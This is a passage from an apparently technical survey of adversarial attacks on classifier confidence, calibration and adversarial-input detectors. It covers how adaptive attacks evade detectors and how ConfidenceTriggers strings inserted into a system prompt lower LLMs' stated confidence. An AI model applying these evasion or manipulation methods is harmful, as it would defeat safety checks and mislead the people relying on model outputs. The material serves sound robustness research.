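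Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked a version of EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training intended to improve accuracy on ordinary pictures. The training helped against smaller changes: at a budget of 0.0005, the network's AURC was 14.5%, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary network. Their conclusion that AdvProp gave no significant protection does hold at a budget of 0.005, where its AURC reached 57.0%.

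### Ensembles, dropout and a trained gate

A deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities of separately trained networks, is one of several methods that try to improve on the confidence of a single network. In the white-box test at ε = 0.0005, an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks had an AURC of 13.4%, compared with 26.9% for a single one. At ε = 0.005 the ensemble's advantage was much smaller, with figures of 51.1% and 55.5%.

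Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. At ε = 0.005, an attack on the entropy itself raised MobileNetV2's AURC from 9.4% to 58.8%, but an attack on the softmax score of a single run without dropout unexpectedly raised it further, to 62.3%. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that the softmax score gives the attacker more direct control over the distance to the boundary.

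SelectiveNet has an extra output, the gate, which is trained to decide which inputs to reject. The table gives the error rate among accepted CIFAR-10 pictures at ε = 0.005. The last column gives what that rate would be if the gate accepted every wrong prediction, which is the overall error rate divided by the coverage.

| Network inside SelectiveNet | Coverage | No attack | Attack on the extra output | Attack on softmax | Worst possible |
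|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 64.8% | 0.12% | 7.47% | 7.96% | 7.98% |
| VGG16 | 77.8% | 0.67% | 7.72% | 8.29% | 8.30% |

Again the attack on softmax did more damage, even though the extra output decides which predictions to accept. The extra output accepted nearly every error. With VGG16, accepting all the predictions would have given a lower error rate, 6.5%, than relying on the extra output to select them.

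### Four attacks on calibration

ACE reverses the order of the confidence scores, whatever their values. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) instead tried to spoil the model's calibration by making the values misleading. Each of their four attacks lowers a loss on the altered picture x̃ while keeping the network's original label k the most probable.

| Attack | Loss |
|---|---|
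| Underconfidence | p_k(x̃) − max_{j≠k} p_j(x̃) |
| Overconfidence | 1 − p_k(x̃) |
| Maximum miscalibration | The underconfidence loss if k is correct, the overconfidence loss if it is wrong |
| Random confidence | Whichever of the two losses moves p_k towards a random target between 1/K and 1 |

K is the number of classes. For the cat picture with probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, the underconfidence loss is 0.446 and the overconfidence loss is 0.295.

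The black-box version uses Square Attack, but keeps a change only if it lowers the loss without changing the label. Obadinma and colleagues omitted Square Attack's usual first step, a large change to the whole picture that often flips the label. The white-box version uses ten steps of PGD. Because full steps also flipped too many labels, the attack discards a random 95% of each update when lowering confidence and 20% when raising it. Both versions have an L∞ budget of 0.05, ten times the budget in the ACE tables above.

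### The largest possible calibration error

Maximum miscalibration is named for the ceiling it aims at. Let z_n be the confidence of prediction n, and let c_n be 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Within a bin, positive and negative gaps can cancel, so the ECE is never larger than the average gap:

ECE ≤ (1/N) Σ_n |c_n − z_n|

The top class must have a probability of at least 1/K, since the K probabilities add up to one. The gap for a correct prediction is therefore at most 1 − 1/K, and the gap for a wrong one is at most 1. If the share of correct predictions is q, then

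ECE ≤ q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K

For a classifier with accuracy q = 0.9 and K = 10 classes, the expected calibration error can be at most 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91. An attacker approaches this limit by moving the confidence of correct predictions towards 1/K and that of wrong predictions towards 1. This also puts the correct and wrong predictions in different bins.

An attacker who lowers every confidence to 1/K, whether the prediction is right or wrong, produces an ECE of q − 1/K (0.8 in the example), while one who raises every confidence to 1 produces an ECE of only 1 − q (0.1). Overconfidence alone therefore has little effect on the ECE of an accurate model, but it can defeat a gate completely because every error then passes.

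### Calibration before and after the attacks

Obadinma and colleagues ran the black-box attacks on 500 test pictures per data set, with at most 1,000 tries per picture. GTSRB is a data set of German traffic sign photos, and ViT is a vision transformer. Each cell gives the ECE, then the median number of queries per picture.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ViT | GTSRB, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
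| None | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.019 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540; 43 | 0.572; 62 | 0.396; 103 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124; 1 | 0.043; 511 | 0.029; 1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606; 42 | 0.616; 63 | 0.419; 102 |
| Random confidence | 0.558; 43 | 0.549; 70 | 0.399; 105 |

The overconfidence attack needed a median of one query because most predictions already had a confidence above 99%, where the attack stops. On CIFAR-100, this attack improved ViT's calibration because ViT was underconfident beforehand, with an accuracy of 93.5% and an average confidence of 88.2%.

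Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 predictions with a confidence near 90%, attacks on ResNet-50 needed a median of 6 queries to lower confidence by 10 points and 31 to raise it by the same amount. The shape of the softmax function explains much of this difference. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% reduces the gap between the logits by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% increases it by 2.4.

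The attack reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.606 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, far below the ceiling of 0.99. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limit on tries, but the underconfidence loss also contributes. This loss reaches zero when two classes tie, even though the confidence can still be 0.5. If every correct prediction had a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one had a confidence of 1, the ECE would be 0.56, close to the measured 0.606.

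Pictures altered to lower ViT's confidence also raised ResNet-50's ECE, from 0.051 to 0.104 with Square Attack and to 0.196 with PGD. When Obadinma and colleagues tried the PGD pictures on an ensemble of the two networks, its average confidence fell from 92% to 64%, but its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. The ensemble's accuracy must have fallen almost as far as its confidence, so many of its labels had changed. An attacker therefore cannot be sure of preserving the target model's label without checking it.

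### How the defences fared

The next table gives the ECE of ResNet-50 before and after the maximum miscalibration attack in its black-box version.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | GTSRB ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 → 0.606 | 0.019 → 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.643 | 0.019 → 0.396 |
| Splines | 87.6% | 0.020 → 0.681 | 0.018 → 0.129 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79.0% | 0.035 → 0.431 | 0.017 → 0.160 |
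| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 → 0.504 | 0.020 → 0.324 |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 88.0% | 0.038 → 0.225 | 0.023 → 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 → 0.218 | 0.019 → 0.097 |

Temperature scaling and splines adjust confidence scores to fit ordinary images. They improved or preserved calibration on those images but did not help on CIFAR-100 under attack. Ordinary adversarial training helped more than training on the calibration attacks, but it also reduced accuracy more. Three networks from RobustBench had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 to 0.25 after the attack, but it was already 0.13 to 0.19 before.

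"Adversarial Attack on Attackers" describes a defense that slightly alters a model's output scores, so that an attacker who searches by querying the model is led in the wrong direction. An attacker who can compute the underlying network's gradients does not need those queries, so this result is little evidence of how well the defense works against white-box attacks.

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for this purpose, moves low confidence scores into a narrow range near the top of the scale. It succeeds mostly because of how ECE is calculated. Suppose it maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the range from 0.8 to 1, and a network with 88% accuracy under attack has a confidence of 0.44 in its correct predictions and 1 in its wrong ones. The mapping raises confidence in the correct predictions to 0.89 and lowers the ECE from 0.61 to 0.22, almost exactly the measured change.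 But every wrong prediction still has higher confidence than every correct one, so a gate would do no better than before.

### What the attacker has to know

ACE and maximum miscalibration both require the attacker to know which predictions are wrong. Someone attacking thousands of other people's inputs may not have the true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels, or ignoring the true labels and raising the confidence of every "approve" label while lowering that of every "reject". A person who submits only their own input often knows the true label, as when a fraudster knows that the label "legitimate" is wrong.

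The underconfidence, overconfidence and random confidence attacks do not need this knowledge. By the formulas above, knowing the errors raises the highest ECE an attacker can cause from q − 1/K to 1 − q/K. The difference is (1 − q)(1 + 1/K), roughly the model's error rate, so the knowledge helps little against an accurate model.

Experiments agree fairly well with this estimate. On CIFAR-100, where ResNet-50 had an error rate of 12%, the maximum miscalibration attack produced an ECE 0.07 higher than the underconfidence attack alone. Emde and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 on ImageNet, where such networks misclassify about 24% of images. Their attacks raise or lower the cross-entropy loss for either the true label y or the predicted label ŷ, without changing the prediction. With a budget of 2/255, raising the loss for ŷ increased the calibration error from 3.7% to 25.2%. Raising the loss for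 y, which lowers confidence in correct predictions and tends to raise it in wrong ones, increased the calibration error to 47.2%.

An adversarially trained ResNet50 was steadier but had a calibration error of 9.0% before the attack. Lowering its confidence raised the error to 13.5%. Raising its confidence reduced the error to 0.9%, so the network had been underconfident.

### Dirichlet models and graph networks

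Some models output a measure of uncertainty separate from their class probabilities. A Dirichlet model outputs a positive number α_k for each class. The probability of class k is α_k divided by the total, and the total measures how much evidence the model has. The outputs (3, 1, 1) and (30, 10, 10) both give the first class a probability of 60%, but the standard deviation is 20 percentage points in the first case and 7 in the second. An attacker can therefore target the total while leaving the label and even the probabilities unchanged. Kopetzki and colleagues examined such models in 2021 and, according to *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), showed that the uncertainty estimates become unreliable when inputs are perturbed, though the attacks often reduced accuracy as well.

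Dang and colleagues attack graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as accounts in a payment record, partly by their connections. The attacker adds or removes a few connections. A fraudster might link to trusted accounts to increase the model's confidence in the label "legitimate", or link to a mixture of accounts to reduce a fraud score from 99% to 60%, too low for the system to act on automatically.

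A connection either exists or does not, so the attacker cannot change it by a small amount. Dang and colleagues first used the gradient to estimate the effect of each possible change and picked the best one at each step. The overconfidence loss pushed confidence almost to 1. The underconfidence loss often failed, especially for nodes with a confidence near 55%, because changing a single connection could flip the label.

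Their method, called UGCA, makes several changes:

- It replaces the underconfidence loss with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal probabilities, which for K classes is ln K minus the entropy. For the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the old loss is already zero, but the new one is 0.41 and keeps pushing towards one third each.
- It estimates how much each change would reduce the top class's lead and prefers changes that leave some lead. If the lead is 0.10, the attacker would avoid a connection expected to reduce it by 0.15 and choose one expected to reduce it by 0.06.
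- If a change flips the label anyway, the loss switches to restoring it.
- It follows several promising sequences of changes at once, a technique called beam search, so that one bad choice does not end the attack.

Dang and colleagues tested UGCA, which assumes full access to the model, against five calibration methods on four data sets. They report that it substantially increased the ECE without reducing accuracy. They also argue that more accurate models and data sets with more classes are more vulnerable, which fits the formula q − 1/K for an attack that lowers every confidence.

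### Confidence stated in words

A language model's answer can include a confidence score, for example "A, 80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower this score by changing the prompt's text while keeping its meaning. Their attacks need only the model's replies.

In two of the attacks, the attacker deletes each word in turn to see how much the stated confidence changes, then alters the words whose deletion changed it most. One attack replaces these words with synonyms, and the other also introduces common typing errors. Two simpler attacks make random changes and keep those that lower the confidence.

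Another attack, ConfidenceTriggers, searches for a string of words that lowers the model's stated confidence on many different questions. It starts with random strings drawn from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty, keeps those that lower confidence most, and combines and mutates them over many generations. The attacker adds the best string to the system prompt, the instructions that come before every question, and can reuse it indefinitely. The search would take 8,200 calls to the model with 20 strings, ten generations, five questions per test, four ways of asking for confidence, and 50 questions for the first and last measurements.

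Obadinma and Zhu tested mainly Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on medical, legal and general questions, then checked the results on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. Their attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30%, and most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made matters worse. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so later ones may respond differently.

Obadinma and Zhu did not require their attacks to leave the answer unchanged. Unlike the attacks on classifiers, theirs often changed the answer as well as the confidence, in the worst case for every question the model had originally answered correctly. Someone monitoring accuracy could therefore have noticed many of these attacks.

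### Certified bounds on confidence

The defences in the table above were tested only against particular attacks, whereas a certificate covers every perturbation within its budget. The usual way to certify large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues applied to labels in 2019. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and combines the results. A small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the combined result cannot change much.

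Kumar and colleagues extended the guarantee to confidence in 2020. If p is the average probability of a class over the noisy copies, then for any change with an L2 norm of at most R, the new average lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For p = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, the confidence must stay between 0.63 and 0.91. With σ = 0.25, the range widens to between 0.44 and 0.97. More noise thus gives a tighter guarantee, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify. Kumar and colleagues also derived a tighter bound that uses the whole distribution of probabilities over the noisy copies instead of just their average.

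These budgets are small compared with the attacks. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.25 covers an ACE step of 0.0005 per value, which has an L2 norm of at most 0.19. But a step of 0.005 has a norm of up to 1.9.

### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues assess how badly calibrated the whole system could become by combining the bounds on single predictions into a bound on the Brier score, here the average of (c_n − z_n)² over all predictions. If smoothing also guarantees that no label changes, the worst case is that every correct prediction has its lowest permitted confidence and every wrong one its highest. In the example with five images, if each confidence can move by 0.1, the table's middle column shows the worst case, and the Brier score rises from 0.109 to 0.171.

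The ECE is harder to bound than the Brier score because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose an attack can give a correct prediction any confidence from 0.55 to 0.75, and a wrong one any confidence from 0.35 to 0.55. Moving both to 0.55 maximises the Brier score but puts them in the same bin, where their gaps nearly cancel and the ECE is only 0.05. If the bins are 0.1 wide, moving the correct prediction up to 0.60 puts the two in different bins and raises the ECE to 0.475.

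Emde and colleagues therefore search over both the confidence values and the assignment of predictions to bins. They use the term "approximate certified calibration error" for the largest ECE their solver finds. The solver can miss the maximum and return a value that is too low, so this error is not a true guarantee. The inequality behind the ceiling 1 − q/K gives a looser but valid bound, the average of the largest possible gaps. In the example with two predictions, this bound is 0.5.

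On ImageNet, with 100,000 noisy copies per image, the worst-case Brier score at a perturbation radius of 0.25 roughly doubled for lightly smoothed networks and rose by less than half for heavily smoothed ones. These figures cover only the predictions whose labels the method could certify at that radius.

Emde and colleagues also fine-tuned adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on perturbations chosen to damage calibration. The table compares the best results among networks whose certified accuracy was within three points of the highest. Certified accuracy is the share of predictions that are provably correct at the given radius.

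| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Calibration error, adversarial training | Calibration error, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

Fine-tuning helped most at the larger radii, but the possible calibration error there remained above 40%. On ImageNet, fine-tuning made a difference of only one or two points. Even a radius of 1 is smaller than the L2 norm of a full L∞ step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, which can reach 1.7.

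## Detectors of adversarial inputs and attacks on them

Adversarial training lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures, and even the best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a quarter of attacked pictures. Many researchers have therefore proposed leaving the classifier unchanged and adding a detector that flags pictures someone has tampered with. This seems easier than classifying such pictures correctly, because the detector does not have to identify what they show.

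### Three kinds of detector

The most direct way to detect adversarial inputs is to attack every training picture, then train a second classifier to tell the altered pictures from the originals. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined three such detectors. One adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself. The other two are separate networks, one of which takes the pixels as input and the other the output of the classifier's inner layers.

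Other detectors apply a statistical test to hidden activations. A cat altered to get the label "dog" may still produce activations unlike those of real dogs. Feinman and colleagues measure this with a kernel density estimate:

KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ_{s ∈ X_t} exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

Here h(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, t is the predicted class, X_t is the set of training pictures of that class, and σ sets how quickly each picture's influence fades with distance. Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, which would make the estimate grow with distance. Suppose σ is 1 and there are only two training pictures of dogs. A picture at distances of 0.5 and 1 from them has a density of 0.57, and one at distances of 2 and 3 has a density of 0.009. The detector flags pictures whose density is too low.

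A third design simplifies the picture and checks whether the prediction changes. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the picture, then compares the class probabilities before and after. If they are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 before and 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03 after, the absolute differences add up to 0.08. For an altered picture, they might change from 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02 to 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, a total of 1.36. MagNet simplifies the picture with an autoencoder trained on normal pictures. It can flag a picture because the autoencoder reconstructs it badly or because the reconstruction gets different probabilities. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) counts these two among the most promising detectors, but reports that neither withstands an adaptive attacker with full access.

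### Adding the detector to the attack

Let s(x) be the detector's score and τ the threshold above which it flags a picture. For the density test, s(x) can be −ln KDE(x). An attacker who knows this adds a second penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · [g(x + δ) + max(s(x + δ) − τ, 0)]

The term g measures how far the wanted class trails the leading class. The new term is a penalty that is zero once the picture passes the detector. In the density example, the unusual picture has a score of 4.7, so with a threshold of 1 the penalty is 3.7, and the attacker can use its gradient to make the activations more typical. With a fixed budget, the attacker can instead run PGD on the classification loss minus a multiple of the same penalty.

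To attack the density test, Carlini and Wagner set τ to the median score of the training pictures, so the altered picture had to look more typical than half of them. They first fooled the classifier and then adjusted the result until it passed the test, which let them choose a different c for each phase.

For a detector that is itself a network, they combined the two networks into one. Let d(x) be the detector's output, positive when it flags x. They treat "flagged" as an additional class with the logit

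(1 + d(x)) · max_j z_j(x)

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 3, 2 and 0. If d(x) is 0.5, the new logit is 4.5 and the network outputs "flagged". If d(x) is −0.5, the new logit is 1.5 and the network outputs "cat". To make this four-class network output "dog", an ordinary attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. This works only if the largest logit is positive, which the attacker can ensure by adding the same constant to all the logits.

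An attacker can include simplification in the attack even more easily when it has a gradient. For example, blurring a picture is a weighted sum of pixels, so the attacker can treat it as the network's first layer.

A badly chosen attack objective can make a detector look strong. One of Feinman's detectors uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random units switched off, and flags pictures on which the runs disagree. When Carlini and Wagner used this disagreement in place of d(x), the detector still caught 60% of their pictures. The disagreement depends on probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c worked well. They then dropped this score and looked for a picture that the network would put in the target class in every one of many such runs, which would keep the disagreement low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

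### Ten detectors, three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten defences from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designer trained it, but has to train a substitute on other data.

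The table gives the results for the first two. Principal components are the directions in which a set of data varies, ordered from most variation to least. Distances are average L2 distances from the original picture. Without any detector, the attack on MNIST needed an average distance of 2.05.

| What the defence uses | Zero-knowledge attack | Perfect-knowledge attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeded, distance 2.26 |
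| Separate network on pixels | Caught 98% on MNIST | Always succeeded, distance 2.31 |
| Separate network on inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the pixels | Caught on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Only the first principal components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
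| Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of pictures | Missed, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | Not needed |
| Density of the last hidden layer | Caught on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Distance 3.81 on MNIST |
| Disagreement between random runs | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, distance 3.68 on MNIST |
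| Blurring | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | No increase in distance |

Several detectors failed against attacks that were not designed to evade them. The detector network attached to the classifier's inner layers had caught 99% of images made with FGSM and another simple attack, so its designers' tests measured how well it recognised weak attacks. The density test failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the original images.

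The test on principal components of the pixels separated altered MNIST digits from normal ones only because the attack had made some border pixels slightly positive. In normal MNIST images these pixels are almost always exactly zero, since the digits sit in the middle of the picture. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the test did not separate altered photographs from normal ones.

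Attackers usually needed only limited knowledge to succeed. Against the classifier with an extra class, adversarial images made on a substitute model succeeded 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3 from the originals, compared with 5.1 for an undefended network. An attacker with a separate 5% of the training data evaded the density test without additional distortion.

The most effective defence was to run the network several times with randomness, which on CIFAR-10 raised the distance required for an attack about fivefold, to 1.1, although people still could not see the change. Carlini and Wagner call it the only one of the ten defences that they did not completely break. An attacker with full access had to find pictures that fool many versions of the network, which is about as hard as attacking a network whose internals are hidden.

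### A detector contains a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) gives a more general reason than these ten failures to doubt that the next detector will work. He calls a detector robust on a picture x at distance ε if it accepts x with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every picture within ε of x. He proves that a detector robust on some share of pictures at distance ε can be turned into a classifier whose robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least that share.

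The classifier handles an input x̂, which may be altered, as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output that picture's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on a cat picture at a distance of 8 grey levels, and the attacker has changed each pixel by at most 4. The original picture is within 4 of the altered one, so the search in step 2 can find at least one accepted picture. If it finds a different one, that picture is also within 4 of the altered one and therefore within 8 of the original. The detector accepts only pictures it labels "cat" at that distance, so the answer is still "cat". Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

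The classifier is inefficient because it has to search through every picture within ε/2 of the input. A detector built from a neural network gives no practical way to do this, so nobody can use the construction to build a working system.

Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε, which rejects x̂ if the classifier gives any picture within ε/2 of it a different label. If this detector accepted an altered cat as "dog", the classifier would label every picture within ε/2 of it "dog", including the point halfway back to the original, so it would not be robust on the original. Tramèr states this for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway point. Norms such as L∞ and L2 provide one, but a count of changed pixels may not, because an odd number of changes can't be split in half. The detector also rejects ordinary pictures near a boundary, so its accuracy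 on them may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Checking claims against known classifiers

The theorem lets a reader compare a new detector with results for classifiers, which have been tested much more thoroughly. Many papers on detectors report only false alarms and misses, so Tramèr estimates a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting the rates of false alarms, misses and ordinary classifier errors from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% for L2 changes of up to 4, which gives a bound of 56%. If that were right, there would be a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy for changes of up to 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%.

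The claims made for 12 of 14 published detectors implied that a classifier could be built that was more robust than any then known. The claim for feature squeezing on ImageNet implied a robust accuracy of 67%, while the best classifier at the time had 54%. Most of the papers presenting these detectors tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as if they covered every attack.

Some older claims about detectors would still imply record robust accuracy. The results claimed for Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector, which measures how far hidden activations lie from the class averages, implied 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10/255. The leading network on RobustBench has 73.71% at the smaller budget of 8/255. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) attacked Lee and colleagues' detector at a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. With a threshold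 that rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images, the detector had an error rate of 94.1%.

The comparison alone cannot refute a claim, because an inefficient classifier might in principle be far more robust than any that people can run. Tramèr doubts this, because robust training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, which suggests that robustness is limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation. Certified results also fit the theorem well. A certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

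### Training a network to be unsure

Stutz and colleagues used the classifier's own confidence instead of a separate detector. Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to give confident predictions for every image within the perturbation budget. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), trains it to lower its confidence as an image moves away from the original, so that a threshold can reject altered images. They hoped confidence would also stay low for perturbations beyond the training budget and for other kinds of attack.

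In each batch, half the pictures are clean. For the other half, PGD looks for the change δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability. The network then learns to output a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all K classes:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ)/K, with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

With ρ = 10 and ten classes, the target probability for the true class is 100% on the clean image, 41% when the perturbation uses a tenth of the budget, and about 10% when it uses half.

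On SVHN, CCAT had a lower error rate than ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse against the attack used in training but much better against some others. For L2 changes of up to 2 on CIFAR-10, which neither network had trained on, the error rate was 52.2% for CCAT and 98.4% for ordinary adversarial training.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) objects that CCAT controls the probability of the true class during training but thresholds the highest class probability at test time, which is a different quantity exactly when the network misclassifies the input.

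Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) retested CCAT with a larger set of adaptive attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. The table gives error rates under L∞ attacks in both papers, with confidence thresholds for all networks.

| Data and budget | Ordinary, Stutz | CCAT, Stutz | Ordinary, Chen | CCAT, Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.7% | 7.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100% | 11.9% | 100% | 24.5% |
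| SVHN, about 8/255 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 53.9% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, about 16/255 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | 62.7% | 68.4% | 50.0% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, about 16/255 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% | 91.2% |

The two papers' figures are not directly comparable, because Chen, Raghuram and colleagues also count a rejected clean picture as an error, and their thresholds on SVHN and CIFAR-10 reject 5% of correctly classified clean pictures rather than 1%. Comparisons within each study are fair, and under the stronger attacks CCAT lost its large advantage on SVHN but kept its advantage on MNIST at 0.4. In the original paper, the best single run of an attack on SVHN produced an error rate of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each picture over 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. Such a large increase from more attempts was a warning that better attacks might raise the error rate further.

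### The cost of saying no

Most of these tests count rejecting an altered picture as a success. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to step in. An attacker can exploit this by making the smallest change that causes a rejection. CCAT is vulnerable to such attacks because its training target falls steeply near the clean picture. For 99.3% of MNIST test digits, some change of at most 0.02, or about five grey levels, made it reject the picture. If rejections of changes within 5% of the training budget count as errors, CCAT's error rate on MNIST rises from 16.8% to 92.6%, and that of ordinary adversarial training from 8.4% to 8.5%.

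Their own method, CPR, resembles the detector in Tramèr's converse. It runs PGD on each input image within a small radius and rejects the image if the label changes. To attack CPR, they searched for images that keep the same wrong label after this internal PGD step, using BPDA to approximate the step's gradient because it has no usable one. CPR reduced the error rate of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 50.0% to 42.9% at 8/255. This claim passes Tramèr's check, because it implies a classifier with 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255, and other classifiers had already reached about 79%. Since the same researchers designed the defence and the attacks, others may still find a stronger attack.

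### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders of detection can still argue that a detector is worth having, because many attackers will use ready-made tools and never learn which detector they face. The check with random runs caught 95% of a strong attack on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it. A detector can also make an informed attacker work harder. Against CCAT, Stutz and colleagues needed up to 1,000 steps per run, compared with 200 against ordinary adversarial training. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) find in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* that detectors of unfamiliar inputs also struggle with adversarial ones, but they do not regard resistance to adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal for such detectors.

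This is a reasonable argument for adding a detector as an extra check that takes little computation, but a weak one for relying on it. One skilled person can adapt an attack and publish the code, and the limited-knowledge results suggest that others could use it without access to the detector. Even the claim about uninformed attackers needs to be tested with a strong attack. For instance, the cascade of tests on inner layers had false-alarm rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 when Carlini and Wagner trained it to recognise their attack.

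### A recent test: do two tasks agree?

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, propose a detector for automated driving. One network draws labelled boxes around objects, and another outlines their exact shapes (segmentation). A box and an outline match if they have the same label and overlap enough. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of boxes that match and the share of outlines that match, and the detector flags an attack when the score is low. For example, if there are ten boxes and eight outlines, and six of them match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

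They first attacked one network at a time with 40 steps of PGD at 16/255. Against this attack, the best pairs of networks reached an AUROC of 99.9%. They also ran an attack on both networks and an adaptive attack that rewards agreement between them, because the first attack ignores half the system. The table gives each network's mean average precision, a standard score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects.

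| Attack | Boxes | Shapes | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On boxes only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On shapes only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack severely degraded both networks' output, and the detector still had an AUROC of 95%. This is better evidence than most of the papers in Tramèr's survey offered. But the attack increased the similarity between the networks' preliminary proposals, before they discard duplicates, instead of optimising the consistency score, and Chen, Monteuuis and Petit acknowledge that they could improve this objective. The scores in the table also match a different pair of networks from the pair that reached 99.9%. Even with an AUROC of 95%, a threshold that flags 5% of clean frames would raise about one false alarm a second at the detector's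 speed of 20 frames a second.

The attack also aimed to cause as many errors as possible, which makes it hard to keep the two networks in agreement. A real attacker may want to hide only one pedestrian. If both networks miss that pedestrian and agree on everything else, the consistency score is a perfect 1. Even if only one network misses one of ten objects, the score is 0.95, above the clean average of 0.91. In a road test, the detector raised an alarm over a printed stop sign, but that sign was designed to fool only the network that draws boxes.

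## Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors

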